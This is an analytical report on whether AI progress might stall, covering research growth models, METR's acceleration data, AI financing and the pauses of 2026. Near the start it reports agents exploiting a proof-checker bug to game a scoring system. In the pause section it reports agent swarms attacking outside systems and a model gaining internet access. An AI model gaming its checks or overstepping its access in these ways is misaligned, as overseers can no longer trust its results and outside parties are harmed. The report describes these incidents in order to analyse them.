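A scoring program can also fail by rewarding the wrong thing. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents quickly adopted the trick, although some objected and tried to alert the organisers. If developers trained a model on such scores, its scores would rise without any gain in mathematical ability. Better scoring is possible, but nobody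 yet knows how to score general intelligence that exceeds the test writers' own.

### Memory and reliability

A typical model lacks continual learning, the ability to keep learning during use. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so nothing it works out in one task carries over to the next unless someone saves it as text. Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compares current AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". This matters because much human skill comes from months of practice with particular colleagues, customers and tools.

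Developers have partial solutions to the problem of continual learning, such as letting a system save notes, search them later and read long documents before it starts work. These work well for facts, but less well for judgement that people find hard to write down. Genewein and colleagues consider continual learning a large open problem that many researchers are trying to solve within the current approach, so it may slow progress without ending it.

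The gap between sometimes completing a task and reliably completing it is easier to measure. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If failures had come at a constant rate per minute, the 80% horizon would have been about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes. The model must therefore have failed at some fairly short tasks for reasons unrelated to length. The test had few long tasks, so the 50% horizon is quite uncertain. Later models do better at both levels, but a company that needs 99.9% reliability will have to wait much longer than the 50% figures suggest.

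### LeCun's argument and the bear case

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence at any scale. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. A model produces one token after another, and if each has probability p of keeping the answer on course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability pⁿ, which approaches zero as the answer gets longer. But this applies only if the model can't recover from a mistake. A system that runs the program it has written, reads the error message and fixes the fault can recover from many mistakes.

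LeCun's other argument is that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a language model, which would take a person more than 100,000 years to read. Critics reply that people who are blind from birth also learn to reason, and that developers now train models on images and video too. Still, AI does better in mathematics than in housework, which fits LeCun's argument. He proposes "world models" that learn to predict how a situation will change without predicting every pixel. If he is right about both the problem and the solution, AI could keep progressing after language models stall.

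Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, comes to a similar conclusion for different reasons. (In finance, a bear is an investor who expects prices to fall.) Ruthenis expected larger models to bring smaller and smaller improvements. He thought reinforcement learning would work well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, but wouldn't generalise to long, open-ended work. He expected people to overestimate the models because benchmarks reward what the models are good at and because fluent text looks like understanding. He still thought someone would eventually find a different approach, probably in the 2030s.

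Much of the evidence since then is compatible with the bear case. AI systems have produced proofs that would have astonished mathematicians in 2024, but a computer can check a formal proof, so Ruthenis could have expected this. Large gains in work that no program can score would be better evidence against the bear case. AI research is partly work of this kind, which is one reason the data on automated research matter.

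Genewein and colleagues discuss another possible ceiling, the "abstraction barrier". Current models learn mainly from concepts that people have already put into words, and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. They imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They consider it highly improbable that such a model could work out general relativity without concepts like universal gravitation or calculus. But people needed centuries of experiments to form those concepts, so the comparison is a little unfair. If new concepts require experiments, AI could still discover them, but only as fast as the experiments run.

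### Ideas that get harder to find

Progress can also slow without reaching a fixed limit. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. Moore's Law had continued at about the same pace since the early 1970s, but it took about 18 times as many researchers, so research productivity had fallen by the same factor. It had also fallen in farming and medicine, and in the American economy as a whole it had halved about every 13 years.

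Economists describe this with a growth equation:

g = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of technology, A is its level, S is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

If effort stays constant, growth slows toward zero. Suppose that β is 1 and technology starts at a level of 1 with growth of 10% a year. It gains 0.1 every year, so after 10 years its level is 2 and it grows by 5% a year, and after 30 years its level is 4 and it grows by 2.5% a year. Technology keeps improving, but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

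For growth to stay constant, effort has to rise enough to cancel the effect of β. This happens when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of technology, so:

λ/β = growth of technology / growth of effort

Under Moore's Law, chips improved by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%, a ratio of about 5. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI algorithms became three times as efficient each year while research inputs also roughly tripled, a ratio of about 1. AI research has therefore needed much faster growth in effort for the same rate of improvement. No company can triple its staff and computers every year for long, so on these figures AI progress would slow down unless something other than people supplied the effort.

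### When AI does the research

AI could supply the research effort itself. Genewein and colleagues point out that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, 18 times as many AI systems could do research at the same cost after little more than a year. The semiconductor industry took decades to increase its human research effort by that much.

Suppose that AI does all the research and that effort rises in proportion to the level of technology, so that S is proportional to A. The growth equation becomes:

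g = θ · A^(λ−β)

with a new constant θ. Everything now depends on which exponent is larger. If λ exceeds β, each improvement in AI adds more research effort than the next improvement requires, and growth speeds up. If β exceeds λ, growth fades, although more slowly than with constant effort. If they are equal, growth continues at a constant rate. The table sets β at 1 and shows how the growth rate would change as technology improves.

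| Research effort | Growth rate after a tenfold improvement | After a hundredfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (λ has no effect) | 10% of the starting rate | 1% |
| Supplied by AI, λ = 0.75 | 56% | 32% |
| Supplied by AI, λ = 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Supplied by AI, λ = 1.25 | 178% | 316% |

In the last case, technology becomes infinite on a fixed date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. If growth started at 100% a year, that date would be four years away. No real quantity becomes infinite, so some other limit would intervene. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies one such limit, the time each round of improvement takes. A company has to design, train and test a model before the model can help build the next one. Growth can reach infinity on a fixed date only if the time for each round shrinks rapidly towards zero. If a round always takes at least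 a month, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite on any date.

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so the real condition is stricter. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would accelerate if the number of people and chips stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. With a λ/β ratio of 1, research effort must rise by at least 1% whenever algorithms become 1% more efficient. On the Epoch index, this means each extra point of AI capability has to make research 15% more productive.

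The best available estimate of the gain per point is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when AI tools gave programmers little or no measurable benefit. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is close to 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions and because programming is only part of research. But they also think the gain per point is increasing, so an average since early 2025 could understate it. Two of them work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and wrote in a separate note about the paper that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

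Extra researchers of any kind still need computers for their experiments. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computation for experiments and other work besides final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If a company added a thousand AI researchers but no chips, many of them might have to wait for computer time. Nobody has a good estimate of how far clever ideas can replace experiments.

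### The laboratories' own data

AI companies use AI heavily in their own research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The programmer Willison (2026) describes a chart showing that the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of these agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This spending doesn't measure how much more researchers discover by using the agents.

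The effect on output is harder to measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day to its products and systems as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that each researcher's total output must have more than doubled if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. In a METR survey of technical workers, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew how unreliable such impressions can be. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster.

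The strongest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing researchers. They found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's version of the Epoch index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. As Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

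METR's result has weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to score and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The acceleration was only 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could help others go faster.

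METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind several times during the study. Readers can't check its reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Six weeks before METR's report, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI-run research was nowhere near a runaway, and that the feedback loop would need to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a much smaller gap, since 15% is less than twice 9%. Most of the difference could come from the fourfold productivity gain. On their scale, Naam's range corresponds to a total gain of only about 1.3 to 1.6 times, near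 the bottom of what technical workers report about themselves.

Naam also cited OpenAI data showing that AI could automate only short pieces of research, and noted that no acceleration was visible. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* adds that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found progress speeding up but each unit of it costing more, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

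METR's report weakens Naam's claim that there was no acceleration, at least for Anthropic, but it doesn't refute his main argument. Anthropic's staff and its computers for experiments were also growing, so the acceleration doesn't show what would happen if AI were the only input that improved. Anthropic's researchers also told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant and that AI made few fully independent contributions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Naam disputes that it compounds.

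### Acceleration followed by a stall

AI progress could accelerate rapidly and then stall if AI speeds up only some kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using one unit of computation, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computation that process needs to zero, the total falls only from two units to one. Efficiency doubles, perhaps very quickly, and then stops improving until someone makes progress on the other process.

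Some improvements also have a limit. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed. AI will probably help most with work like this, because a researcher can measure the result within minutes. A new model design is much harder to judge, because an idea that works in a small test may fail in a full training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

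The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about AI's research abilities. According to Noahpinion, he thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI systems' great persistence let them find many results that people had missed. If he is right, AI could also improve the harder parts of research. Otherwise, it may use up the easy improvements faster than people would have and make progress stall sooner.

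## Could a loss of funding or a deliberate pause stop AI progress?

A financial crash would probably slow AI progress for several years without stopping it. A deliberate pause could stop it, because companies can choose not to build better models. But the pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks, and a pause of several years would require rival companies and governments to agree.

### How revenue pays for better models

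Someone has to pay for a data centre before anyone knows how much its models will earn. An AI developer expects a more capable model to bring in more customers, so it signs contracts for more computing power. A cloud company borrows against those contracts to buy chips. The lender gets its money back only if customers find the model useful enough to pay for, and start using it soon enough.

If revenue falls short, lenders charge more or refuse to lend, cloud companies order fewer chips, and developers train their next models with less computation than planned. Those models improve less over their predecessors, so customers have less reason to increase their spending.

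Weak demand is a bigger danger than expensive credit. Suppose a cloud company borrows $10 billion for a data centre and must repay it in equal instalments over five years, because chips age quickly. At 5% interest it pays about $2.3 billion a year, and at 15% about $3.0 billion. Tripling the interest rate therefore raises the payments by 29%, but if the rent it charges for chips fell by half, the company would lose half its income.

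### Borrowing and spending in 2026

Companies issued more than $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, according to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), a December review in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság. The largest cloud and data centre companies issued $279 billion of it, more than two and a half times their 2025 total.

Meta expected to invest at least $135 billion in 2026, and in the third quarter it spent over $2 billion more cash than it took in. It also planned to spend about $825 billion on leases and other contracts over the coming years, including more than $450 billion on leases it can't cancel. These figures come from Formosa Deportiva's *Turmoil hits AI buildout as neoclouds face pressure*, a repost of an October CNBC report.

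AI developers' finances vary widely. Világgazdaság cites a report that OpenAI expected revenue of $35 billion in 2026 but might spend $45 billion more cash than it earned, a shortfall about 80% larger than it had forecast. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row. The company began trading on the stock market on 19 November after raising $81 billion, the largest share offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

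A month before that offering, investors had become nervous about AI debt. They can insure a bond with a credit default swap, whose price, called the spread, rises with the risk that the borrower won't pay. Oracle's spread reached a record 2.88% in October, so insuring $100 of its bonds cost $2.88 a year, according to *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, a Reuters report in The Standard. If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, the conventional assumption, that spread implies a default probability of roughly 4.8% a year (2.88% ÷ 0.6).

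| Company | Spread in October 2026 | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.24% | 10% |
| Oracle | 2.88% | 21% |
| SoftBank, an investor in AI | 4.24% | 30% |
| CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips | more than 10% | more than 55% |

The true probabilities are probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for bearing the risk. But the ranking is still informative. CoreWeave loses money and owes nearly $50 billion, while Meta can pay for much of its construction with advertising revenue.

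Reuters and CNBC both described severe losses for indebted companies but no general crash. CoreWeave and two similar companies lost well over 30% of their market value in October. The Nasdaq index fell only 0.7% in the worst week CNBC described, and the largest technology companies kept their investment-grade credit ratings. By December, Világgazdaság found investors more optimistic, although Oracle's and CoreWeave's spreads were still far higher than three months earlier.

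### Is the spending sustainable?

The main argument that the boom can't last is that companies have promised fixed payments out of uncertain revenue. Semafor's *US tech stocks slide as bubble concerns mount* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the hedge fund Bridgewater called the situation "dangerous" because companies could not fund such huge outlays themselves. Semafor's *AI's frontmen are blowing it* put OpenAI's spending commitments at $1.4 trillion, 40 times the $35 billion in revenue the company later expected for 2026. If that revenue doubled every year, OpenAI's total revenue from 2026 onward would pass $1.4 trillion in 2031. At 50% growth a year it would do so in 2033, and at 25% in 2036. These dates assume that all revenue goes toward the commitments, but OpenAI would also have to pay its staff and other bills.

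Optimists reply that demand still exceeds supply. wallstreet-online's *Bringt die Schulden-Falle den KI-Boom ins Wanken?* summarised their argument in the same month, saying that almost every AI company reported that more computing power led directly to more revenue, which would justify the debt for as long as it remained true. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in October 2026 that demand for companies like CoreWeave was "off the charts", but Nvidia sells chips to these companies, so he is not a neutral source.

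Anthropic's costs give better support to the optimists. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, but only 27% (about $2.4 billion) went on serving paying customers. Most of the rest went on training, research and free users. An AI company in financial trouble could therefore cut its costs a great deal and keep its paying customers. But the easiest costs to cut are training and research, which produce better models, so cutting them could slow progress.

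The optimists were right about 2026, when the industry borrowed more than ever even though CoreWeave and Oracle had together lost about 40% of their market value in the autumn of 2025. The debt may still be risky, because bubbles often survive several warnings before they burst. Many of the weakest borrowers will probably fail. The research firm Gartner expects 80% of the specialised AI cloud companies to close or be absorbed by 2030. A wider collapse would probably require revenue growth to falter at the leading developers, and there was little sign of that at the end of 2026.

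### What would survive a crash

Existing models would survive a loss of funding or a pause, because a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, and anyone can download the parameters of open-weight models. Published methods would survive too. Running an existing model costs far less than developing the next one.

If AI companies went bankrupt, their chips would still be usable. After the dot-com crash of 2000, many telecommunications companies failed, but others bought their cables cheaply and used them to carry internet traffic for decades. AI chips would also become cheaper to rent, which could help researchers who still had money. But the chips last only about five years before they fail or become too inefficient to be worth their electricity, so they would not stay useful for as long as the cables did.

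As the previous section explained, progress on the Epoch index would slow from about 16 points a year to about 10 if spending on hardware stopped growing. If companies bought no new chips at all, better algorithms alone would add about 7 points a year by the same calculation. This assumes that research staff keep their jobs and that algorithms can keep improving without larger computers. After about five years the chips would wear out, and the slowdown could turn into a stall.

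Some developers could keep paying for research through a long crash. Anthropic's $81 billion would cover four and a half years of computing if the company received all of it and its computing costs stayed at their early 2026 level. Governments might pay as well, since the United States and China both treat AI as a strategic contest. But governments made many of the cuts in earlier AI winters, and when OpenAI's finance chief suggested in 2025 that the state should "backstop" AI investment, Altman had to retract the idea.

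A loss of funding is more likely to prolong a technical stall than to cause one. If a crash came while models were still improving, investors with cash would have a reason to buy cheap data centres and carry on. That reason would disappear if models had already stopped improving, and the research needed to restart progress would lose its funding.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, without being asked to. OpenAI stopped much of its research that involved running code while it improved its security. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models. OpenAI had to isolate research computers from the internet and add monitoring that uses about 20% as much computation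 as the monitored activity.

Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own models broke into outside systems (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In September another OpenAI model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused again. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models 11 days later, on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

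| What a company held back | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models for release | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic's training of some unreleased models | Resumed after several weeks |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October |
| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Withheld, but OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra |
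| Initial training of Anthropic's next model | Delayed from November to January at the earliest |

Anthropic is the only company publicly known to be holding back a large training run in December. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced the delay on 30 November and said it would last longer if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Anthropic also postponed some releases and the full internal use of one advanced model, but smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

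Even if the whole industry had stopped work for six weeks, it would have missed a gain of less than 2 points on the Epoch index at the usual rate of progress.

### Amodei's proposals

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, though he does not want AI development to stop. He was worried that AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and that a swarm like the one at OpenAI, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. With current models, he believed "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

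His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes legislation that includes limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new advanced model to improve later ones, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If every generation had to wait that long before helping to build the next, there could be at most about four to six generations a year, however capable the models became. Such a law would prevent runaway acceleration but still allow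 very rapid progress.

Critics doubt that AI companies should set their own limits. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow down. A leading company can gain from a rule that makes it harder for others to catch up, even if its fears are sincere. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees with most of the proposed rules but worries that companies could satisfy audits and risk reports without becoming safer.

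### What governments want

The American government has restricted AI when it saw a specific danger. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). These measures limited who could use the models, but developers could still train new ones.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump rejected a general slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's response was also hostile. The state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. The two governments agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and a voluntary White House accord encouraged companies to admit outside evaluators, but neither measure limits how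 fast anyone may develop AI.

### How long could a pause last?

A company that pauses alone can delay the frontier only until its rivals catch up. If it stops for P months and its nearest rival is L months behind and keeps working at the same speed, the frontier stands still for the shorter of the two periods:

delay = min(P, L)

Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A pause by one company could therefore delay frontier AI progress by a few months, and a pause by every American company could delay it by up to a year. The United States would need either China's cooperation or a larger lead to gain the full "year or two" that Amodei wants.

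The formula may underestimate the delay, because followers learn from the leader's products and might slow down if the leader stopped. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and doubts that China would advance the frontier much further on its own.

American companies would also have to agree with one another. Altman and Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's September essay, but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected a slowdown, according to Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026). Competition law could also prevent rivals from jointly limiting output, which is one reason Amodei asks for government support.

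Open-weight models make a pause harder to enforce. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it, and those people can keep modifying it. But they would still need a huge data centre to train a much better one. Open-weight models would therefore undermine a ban on existing capabilities more than a ban on the largest training runs.

An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would tie each pause to a test for dangerous capabilities. If a model showed them, its developer would stop the related work and notify other developers, who would also stop until they had adequate safeguards. In the voluntary version, only public pressure would keep a company from ignoring the result.

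Any longer pause would need inspectors. They could find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city and count its chips, but the same chips can train a new model or serve customers with an old one. Research on algorithms is even easier to hide. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that when METR examined Anthropic's research in October, the company did not let it compare the computing power used for capabilities and for safety. If a company that invited inspectors won't share this, a hostile government is unlikely to. In July, 1,224 employees of AI companies asked the American government to help develop the missing inspection tools. thezvi emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

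Rival countries have kept to long pauses before. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty, and the moratorium lasted almost three years before the Soviet Union broke it. But a large nuclear explosion is much easier to detect than a training run. A worldwide AI pause of several years is possible, but it would need better inspection and much more political support than it had at the end of 2026.

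Even a successful pause might delay AI by less time than the pause lasted. If factories kept making chips during a one-year pause and chip capacity grew at its recent rate, developers would have more than three times as much capacity when the pause ended. Their first new models could then make up for some of the delay.

### Why a pause is the opposite of a stall

A pause may look like a stall from outside, but developers pause because they expect to succeed in building a better model, whereas a stall means they have tried and failed. Ten days before Amodei announced the delay, news broke that an unreleased Anthropic model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

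Investors may also react in opposite ways to a stall and a pause. A stall would reduce the revenue they expect from future models, while a pause can save money without ruling those models out. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, but Világgazdaság also argued that slower development could make the company more profitable.

A company that had run out of ideas could present its stall as a deliberate pause, and some readers took Amodei's first essay as marketing for the share offering. METR's evidence that Anthropic was speeding up in October makes a disguised stall unlikely in this case. A long pause would make a stall harder to rule out, because old evidence of rapid progress would become a weaker guide to what developers could still achieve.

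## Do measurements up to the end of 2026 show progress flattening?

None of the main measures of AI capability had flattened by the end of 2026. The length of the tasks the best systems could complete was still doubling about every four months, and the Epoch Capabilities Index was rising faster than in 2023 and 2024. But AI systems did much worse on ordinary work than on benchmarks, and their reliability at that work was improving more slowly. The data also can't rule out that progress had just begun to slow.

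### Why an S-curve is hard to recognise early

The formula for the logistic function, with ceiling L and inflection point t₀, is:

P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters. The curve then almost coincides with the pure exponential L · e^(r(t − t₀)), which is what a forecaster would find by fitting an exponential to the early data. Dividing this exponential by the logistic function shows how far it overshoots:

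exponential / logistic = 1 / (1 − P/L)

The overshoot depends only on how close P is to the ceiling. In the table, capability is assumed to double every four months at first, roughly the recent pace of time horizons.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Months since the 10% point | Height of the exponential compared with the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.11 times |
| 25% | 6 | 1.33 times |
| 50% | 13 | 2 times |
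| 75% | 19 | 4 times |
| 90% | 25 | 10 times |

When the time horizon reaches 10% of the ceiling, the exponential is only 11% too high, and the error takes another 13 months to reach a factor of two. Early data also contain almost no information about where the ceiling is. At a time horizon of one hour, a curve with a ceiling of 100 hours is 1% below the exponential, and one with a ceiling of 1,000 hours is 0.1% below it.

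Measurement errors are far larger than that. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out that METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. One measurement with that much error could not show that the true curve had fallen to half of the exponential trend. Results from many models reduce the uncertainty, but by less than independent measurements would, because METR tests all the models on the same tasks.

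### METR's time horizons

METR originally estimated that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. They have grown faster since 2024:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
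| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The values for the newest models are the least certain. METR can find the upper limit of a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks, and the longest task in the suite it used until the spring takes a person about 30 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and Mythos came close to exhausting the suite. Lee quotes a METR researcher who called the measurement "extremely noisy."

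In November, METR published a new version with more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. The value for GPT-6 Astra comes from this version. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress that is increasingly difficult to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. This second-hand figure fits the table, where horizons grew from 12 hours to about 40 in the seven months after February, a doubling every four months.

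A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth each year. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* reported the same pace at the beginning of 2026 and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not come by November, but the forecast also covers 2027.

### The claim that the curve had already bent

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the most detailed case for flattening. It fits an S-curve to METR's results for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and finds that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. METR had earlier tried to fit an S-curve to its data, but found an inflection point far in the future.

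They disagreed partly because they measured errors differently. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the time horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for an early model and a recent one. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, so an error of 20 minutes for a model with a three-hour horizon counts 400 times as much as an error of one minute for a model with a four-minute horizon. The last few models therefore determined almost the whole curve. The curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential by this measure, but METR had not optimised its exponential for that measure, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

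Later models soon exceeded the maximum this curve allowed. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 appeared two months after the supposed inflection with a horizon of about three hours, so a curve that passes near it must level off below six hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in the same month that Ge and colleagues published their paper. The 12-hour estimate had a large margin of error, but Mythos and Astra later scored even higher.

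Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which capability is the product of two technologies. One is the base model, which is trained to predict text. The other is reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in many steps, which developers have trained into models since o1. Each follows its own S-curve. The fitted curve for base models bent in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning was projected to bend in June 2026.

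A product of S-curves can look exponential for a long time, because whenever one technology levels off, a newer one is still improving and multiplies the older one's gains. Ge and colleagues prove that if the inflection points are evenly spaced, rapid growth continues until the last one and then stops. On this view, METR's line stays straight only if someone makes another breakthrough in time.

This model's forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month trend until July 2026, then diverged from it. Actual progress was faster than either forecast. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's three hours, they would have reached about nine hours in July, but Mythos had already passed nine hours in the spring.

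The numbers in the two-technology model therefore look wrong, but its main idea could still be right. Reasoning may have more room to improve than the fit suggested, or something else, such as AI's contribution to AI research, may now be driving progress. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that the data then available fitted a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth, and did not claim to have shown that a plateau was coming. They and METR drew opposite conclusions from similar data, which supports their point.

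### What a longer time horizon means

A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They then compared each task's difficulty for AI with the time it takes people.

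Tasks that took humans longer were steadily more difficult over most of the range, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A small improvement in ability therefore produces a large jump in the time horizon between those lengths. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

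This makes a recent slowdown less likely. Between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024, frontier models needed smaller gains in ability to double their time horizon, so METR's chart probably exaggerated progress in those years. Each doubling since then has required a larger gain, yet doublings have come at least as fast. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and when they plotted the estimated abilities directly, the result was almost identical to METR's chart.

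They also warn that nobody knows how difficulty changes beyond 30 hours. If it rises steeply there, horizons could stop growing while AI keeps improving at the same rate. If it flattens again, an ordinary new model could look like a huge leap. METR's November version extends into this range, so a sudden change in its trend over the next year would be hard to interpret.

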